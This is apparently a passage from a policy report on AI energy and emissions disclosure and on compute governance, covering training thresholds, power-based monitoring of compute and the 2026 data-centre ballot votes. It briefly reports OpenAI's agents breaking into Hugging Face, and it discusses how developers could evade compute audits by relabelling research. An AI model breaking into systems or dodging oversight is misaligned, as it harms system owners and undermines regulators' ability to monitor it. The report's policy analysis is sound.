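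Some states collect information for planning the grid. Texas's SB 6, passed in 2025, requires very large new electricity users to tell their utility about their backup generators and any similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. This helps planners avoid counting the same project twice, but it does not produce a public figure for energy or emissions. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have created a voluntary reporting system for AI, but it never became law.

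Organisers unveiled a clean AI pledge at the November 2026 climate talks (The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026)). A pledge is a poor substitute for a reporting rule, because outsiders can't check a promise to use clean power without knowing how much electricity a company uses and where.

Technical standards could supply the missing methods. ISO/IEC 21031, an international standard from 2024, scores software by multiplying the electricity it uses by an emissions factor, adding a share of hardware emissions and dividing by a unit such as a user or a request. Companies cannot lower the score with certificates or offsets, which settles one of the main accounting choices. But each company chooses its own unit, so two scores that meet the standard may not be comparable. The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 revision will also change what companies report, though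 not before 2028.

### Secrecy, cost and misleading precision

Supporters expect publicity to change behaviour. Mary Nichols, a former chair of CARB, told Marketplace that she hopes publishing the figures will push companies to clean up. Customers also need the data for their own accounts. Sasha Luccioni of the Sustainable AI Group told Raimonde and Maxwell that many want to choose AI services with sustainability in mind but are "just flying blind".

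Many AI companies guard this information like a trade secret, according to Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026). They have some reason to, because competitors could use energy figures to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a final training run of 10²⁶ operations used 97 GWh. A competitor who knew the energy use and the type of chip, but only that utilisation might be anywhere from 30% to 50%, would estimate between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. Energy per token would also reveal something about a service's costs and profit margin.

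This is a good reason not to publish detailed figures for each model immediately, but a weak reason to withhold annual totals, which combine many models and experiments. A regulator could also receive the details immediately and publish them a year or two later, when many of the models would no longer be in service. Meta has published chip-hours and emissions for its Llama models, and Google has published the energy used by a median prompt, so some disclosure seems compatible with competition.

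The business groups also object to the burden. The California Chamber of Commerce called the two state laws "untenable mandates" (CalChamber (2025)). This objection is strongest for a retailer with thousands of suppliers. For a developer with over $1 billion in revenue and a few computing providers, the main expense would be getting readings from the providers' existing meters. A law could reduce that expense by requiring data-centre operators to tell each large customer how much electricity it used.

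Misleading precision is a harder problem. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the US, said of emissions from training and hardware that "there's not a standardized way to measure those emissions yet". If a law required a single figure for emissions per prompt, companies would have to guess how many prompts a model will answer in its lifetime, and readers might compare the guesses as if they were measurements. The EU's form specifies at least two significant figures for training energy, even though including experiments and failed runs can double or triple the amount.

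Waiting for an agreed method would not solve this problem, because no method can determine how much a model will be used in the future. A rule can avoid the problem by requiring companies to report quantities they can measure and leaving the division to readers. Companies can report total electricity use without a forecast, and if they have to estimate part of a total, they can state how much of it is estimated.

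### A minimum set of fields

Eight fields would be enough to reconstruct most of the figures that companies and their critics now dispute. Each developer would fill them in once a year, counting all rented computing, whatever scope it falls in. The example uses the invented chatbot service and assumes that its developer rents all its computing from cloud companies.

| Field | Entry for the invented service |
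|---|---|
| **Electricity** | |
| 1. Serving, including idle machines and overhead | 87.6 GWh |
| 2. Development, with final training runs listed separately | 291 GWh, of which 97 GWh for the final run |
| 3. Source, by grid region or on-site fuel, and whether owned, leased or cloud | All cloud, one US grid region |
| 4. Work done: requests, and tokens by type | 365 billion prompts |
| **Emissions** | |
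| 5. On-site and location-based | 139 kt |
| 6. On-site and market-based | 51 kt |
| 7. Share of hardware emissions, with the assumed lifetime | 13 kt, six years |
| **Claimed effects, in a separate statement** | |
| 8. Change in total emissions, with the assumed alternative | 152 kt avoided, if new wind farms replaced gas power |

Under SB 253 as it now stands, the same developer could report zero Scope 2 emissions for this service. With the eight fields, a reader could divide 87.6 GWh by 365 billion prompts to get a mean of 0.24 Wh per prompt, or 1.04 Wh with development included. A reader who distrusts the company's certificates could use the location-based emissions figure, and one who wants a marginal estimate could apply a rate for the grid region.

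The list leaves out PUE because the electricity totals already include overhead. It also leaves out energy per prompt, which readers can calculate, and any allocation of training to individual requests, which would require a forecast. Splitting electricity between serving and development would still take judgement, since the same machines can do both. Companies would need a common rule, such as splitting it in proportion to the hours each machine spends on the two uses.

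The separate statement for claimed effects follows the GHG Protocol's approach to avoided emissions, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is another argument for it in the United States. The first six fields are mostly facts about the electricity the developer paid for and the work it did, similar to the disclosures the court allowed. An estimate of what would have happened without a wind farm is closer to the predictions the court objected to in SB 261. A legislature could require the first seven fields and make the eighth optional, provided that any company publishing a claimed effect also states the alternative it assumed.

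## Using energy figures to govern computing power

A developer's electricity use is also a rough sign of how much computing it does, and some governments regulate AI by the amount of computing. Compute governance means overseeing powerful AI through rules about chips, data centres or training runs. Barnett (2025) describes several options: requiring developers to report training runs above a set size, monitoring or banning those runs, and restricting a rival country's access to chips.

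IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares computing power to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated and controllable. It acknowledges the opposing view that controlling computing power is futile because new methods keep reducing how much of it AI needs.

### Thresholds in current law

The main regulatory thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a safety law separate from the emissions law SB 253, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

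| Law | Operations in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft and attack |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
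| SB 53, developers with over $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ | Also publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the EU duties, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the Californian ones. Developers in the EU calculate their own totals, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. They have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the higher threshold or they expect it to. The lower threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model above 10²³ that does not qualify because it can only transcribe speech.

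New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

Rules for counting computing operations can differ from those for counting emissions. SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scored results, as well as those in the original training run. In the EU, the count for a distilled model must also include the operations used to create the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends leaving the original model's training out of the distilled model's carbon footprint. Each rule suits its purpose, because a distilled model may inherit dangerous abilities from the original, but producing it does not require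 training the original again.

### Electricity as a stand-in for operations

The training run of 10²⁶ operations worked out earlier used 97 GWh, which is about 290 billion operations per joule. To estimate the number of operations from the electricity alone, a regulator would have to guess the chips, their utilisation and the number format, which is the number of bits that represent each value. Recent chips typically perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so they do twice as many per joule if their power draw stays the same.

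| How the developer used 97 GWh | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's chips, as OpenAI ran them in 2020 | 0.24 × 10²⁶ |
| Recent chips, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| Recent chips, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Recent chips, 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Recent chips, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Even among recent chips, runs that use the same amount of electricity can fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 or well above it. The uncertainty is growing, because 8-bit operations are 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to a comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. SB 53 counts an operation in either format as one operation, so switching a planned run from 16-bit to 8-bit leaves its legal status unchanged but could halve its electricity use.

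A site's electricity use also includes more than the law counts. The hypothetical chatbot service used 291 GWh for development, of which 97 GWh went to the final training run. Converting all 291 GWh into computing operations would give 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the total for the released model.

### Operations as a guide to capability

The number of operations used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but still considers computing power perhaps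 the most important resource for AI research.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ about 15 months later, and the electricity used on the same chips would fall from 97 to 9.7 GWh. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, whether the law sets the threshold in operations or in gigawatt-hours.

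Reinforcement learning weakens the link further for any rule that covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is almost identical, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. A limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

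According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point but had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

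OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold for leaving the break-in outside the scope of California's SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. But SB 53 also limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception that raise catastrophic risk, so lowering the compute threshold alone might not have made the break-in reportable.

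Operation counts still have a practical advantage over capability tests because a developer can calculate them before training begins. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to stop advances that need little computing power but may affect those that need a lot, which are often the most significant. A threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor way to judge whether a model is safe.

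### What the Anthropic disclosure means for energy estimates

Many outside estimates of training energy start from a guess at the number of operations. If the guess is too high, the energy estimate will be too, but not always by the same factor. In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, revised his figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit format. He now thinks they more likely used about a quarter as many, in 16-bit format.

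With the chip power and utilisation assumed earlier, the first guess implies about 146 GWh of electricity and the second about 73 GWh. The second involves a quarter as many operations but still uses half as much electricity, because each 16-bit operation takes twice as long.

The disclosure gives only an upper limit for most of the models. It does not rule out larger runs for Anthropic's most powerful models, and Nesov expects that some of them exceeded 10²⁶. It also does not lower estimates of the company's total electricity use that are based on its data centres and computing contracts. If final training runs used less of that electricity than analysts thought, then experiments, serving customers or idle machines used more.

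### What power readings can check

A site's energy use sets an upper limit on the training done there. With 8-bit operations and 50% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 39 GWh on the recent chips in the table. If a site used only 20 GWh in a year, its operator could not have completed such a run there that year on those chips.

A regulator can also use the readings to check a developer's report. Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations at a site that drew 300 megawatts for 90 days, or 648 GWh. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the run would use about 78 GWh, or 12% of the total. The developer would have to explain the other 570 GWh, perhaps with records of experiments and customer requests.

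Large sites are hard to hide from an electricity supplier. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that 300 megawatts could power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit format, these chips would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, which is 13 times the Californian threshold. Power from on-site generators would not appear in the supplier's records, so an inspector would also need fuel data or satellite images.

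Smaller runs are much harder to find. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs 45 megawatts, and one of 10²⁵ needs only 4.5. The 403 US data centres in the Harvard study used an average of about 200 GWh a year, enough for two runs of 10²⁶, so their size does not show which of them train AI. Even at a site full of AI chips, the user may not be a frontier developer, because other companies use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

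For this reason, backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities need. If they still need well over 10²⁶ operations, inspectors can focus on a manageable number of sites.

### Separating training from serving

Electricity readings alone do not show what the chips were doing. A steady load might suggest training, since customer demand often rises and falls over the day, but an operator can also keep the load steady by running experiments in quiet hours. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model generates large numbers of answers in both cases.

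*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its chip type, chip-hours, user, model and purpose. Power readings could help test whether such a log is complete. If the log lists 10 million chip-hours at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the expected electricity use is 14 GWh. A meter reading of 20 GWh would suggest that about 4 million chip-hours are missing from the log, or that the machines drew more power than expected.

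The same check would not detect a false label. In Dean and Larsen's example, limits reduce research to improve capabilities from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. A company could return to 66%, more than tripling this research, with little change in its electricity use. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to evade, but argue that additional audits could limit the error to about 6%.

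Auditors also need an agreed definition of research that improves capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work in the definition than let companies relabel research to escape a limit. Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let independent evaluators verify such figures from inside the company.

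### Matching each policy to a figure

Most policies that limit AI's energy use, emissions or computing power need a different figure from the one a company is most likely to publish.

| Policy | Figure needed | Wrong figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency standard | Energy per completed task, with all serving equipment | Energy per token | Agents that reread long texts look efficient |
| Electricity price for large users | Cost of the extra plants and power lines | Average cost of the whole grid | Other customers pay part of the cost |
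| Carbon tax | Emissions at each power plant | Data centre's market-based emissions | Certificates remove the tax but not the emissions |
| Siting permit | Change in emissions at this site and at the likely alternative | Grid average | A refusal can appear to save emissions that only move |
| Clean-supply condition | New clean generation that would not otherwise exist | Annual certificates | Gas plants can meet the added demand |
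| Power cap | Metered use, including on-site generation | Reserved grid capacity | Electricity use can grow within the cap |
| Training cap | Operations in every stage of training | Electricity use | The limit loosens as chips improve |

An efficiency standard does not limit total electricity use, so its effect depends partly on rebound, the increase in use that can follow when efficiency improves. A standard based on energy per token would favour coding agents, which use less energy per token than a short chat but far more per request.

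How electricity is priced determines who pays for new supply. Suppose supplying existing customers on the 100 TWh grid costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and new data centres need another 10 TWh, which costs $90 per megawatt-hour to supply. If everyone pays the same price, that price rises to about $62.70 per megawatt-hour, and existing customers pay roughly $270 million more a year. Charging the data centres a separate price of $90 would avoid this increase.

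Governments can tax carbon emissions from power plants without estimating AI's energy use. At $50 a tonne, a gas plant that emits 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour pays $20 per megawatt-hour. If that raised a data centre's electricity price from $80 to $100, and electricity is about 10% of the cost of computing, that cost would rise by 2.5%. Even with Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.11, which probably overstates the response of the whole market, computing use would fall by less than 3%. The tax would probably change how electricity is generated more than how much computing is done.

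Refusing a siting permit for a data centre can raise total emissions if the operator builds elsewhere, and a state cannot tell whether it will from the average emissions of its own grid. Suppose a state refuses a data centre that would have used 1 TWh a year from gas plants, adding 0.40 Mt of emissions. If the operator builds in another state where coal plants meet the demand at 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, the new site adds 1.0 Mt, so the refusal raises total emissions by 0.60 Mt. If new wind farms meet the demand there instead, the refusal prevents 0.40 Mt.

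If a condition requiring a data centre to use clean electricity is poorly written, the operator could satisfy it by buying certificates from an old wind farm while gas plants meet the new demand. A stricter condition could prevent the data centre from opening until a new clean plant supplies the same grid. But if the new plant takes another project's place in the queue for grid connections, total clean supply may not rise.

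The effect of a power cap also depends on whether it limits reserved capacity or metered use. Smith and colleagues assume that US data centres draw on average half of the capacity they reserve, so electricity use could double under a cap on reserved capacity. A cap on metered use prevents rebound at that site, but the operator can still expand elsewhere. The amount of AI work can also grow under a cap on metered use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

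Stopping a training run does not necessarily save electricity, because the operator can use the chips to serve customers instead. If the invented service stopped development and spent the same 291 GWh on answering prompts at 0.24 Wh each, it could answer another 1.2 trillion prompts. A climate analyst who counted the 291 GWh as a saving would be wrong if customers wanted those answers. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training without building anything, which matters for safety.

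### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data-centre industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

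*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the successful measures banned construction or halted all planned projects, and that 77% of voters across the measures opposed development. Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. An organiser in Florida said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Opponents also cited water use and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control to these concerns.

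These concerns, rather than the risks of AI models, drove the limits on computing. Assessing them also requires local figures. A town needs to know how much water the site would take from the local supply. At Google's average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, computers that used 1 TWh a year would need about 1.15 billion litres for cooling. Adding the water used at distant power stations would make the footprint more complete but overstate the demand on the town's supply.

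A local ban directly prevents on-site water use and pollution from generators. It protects residents from higher electricity bills less reliably, because if the operator moves the project to another town served by the same utility, the grid must still meet the same demand and residents may pay just as much. A separate electricity price for large users would address bills more directly.

The political dispute over data centres has already reached the state level. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centres until legislators could pass restrictions. James Talarico, elected to the US Senate, had called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that could cost Texas nearly $3.3 billion. A state moratorium would stop developers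 from moving projects to another town in the state, but not from moving them to another state.

### Combining environmental and safety limits

Supporters of a joint rule could point out that environmental and safety regulators need much of the same data, such as a site's electricity use, the number and type of its chips, and how it divides its computing between development and serving customers. Collecting this data once would save companies money and let each regulator check the other's figures. A joint rule might also attract wider support, since many people who have no opinion on training thresholds worry about their electricity bills.

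Environmental and safety aims conflict. More efficient chips reduce the electricity needed for a given task, but they also let a developer perform more training operations within the same power limit. Safety regulators may want developers to use more computing power for testing and monitoring, which would raise energy use. Regulators may also want to keep the details of sensitive sites confidential, while residents need public figures on water use and pollution.

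A single limit designed to satisfy both groups could also cover the wrong sites for each. A ban on large data centres would stop sites for video streaming and office software along with those for frontier training, while leaving existing AI chips in use. A training threshold would not restrict a huge site that only serves customers, even if that site strains the local grid.

Shared records with separate limits would keep most of the benefits of a joint rule and avoid most of these conflicts. California law already requires some separation at the local level, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian town can still limit a data centre's water use, but it cannot add its own safety rules for the models trained there.
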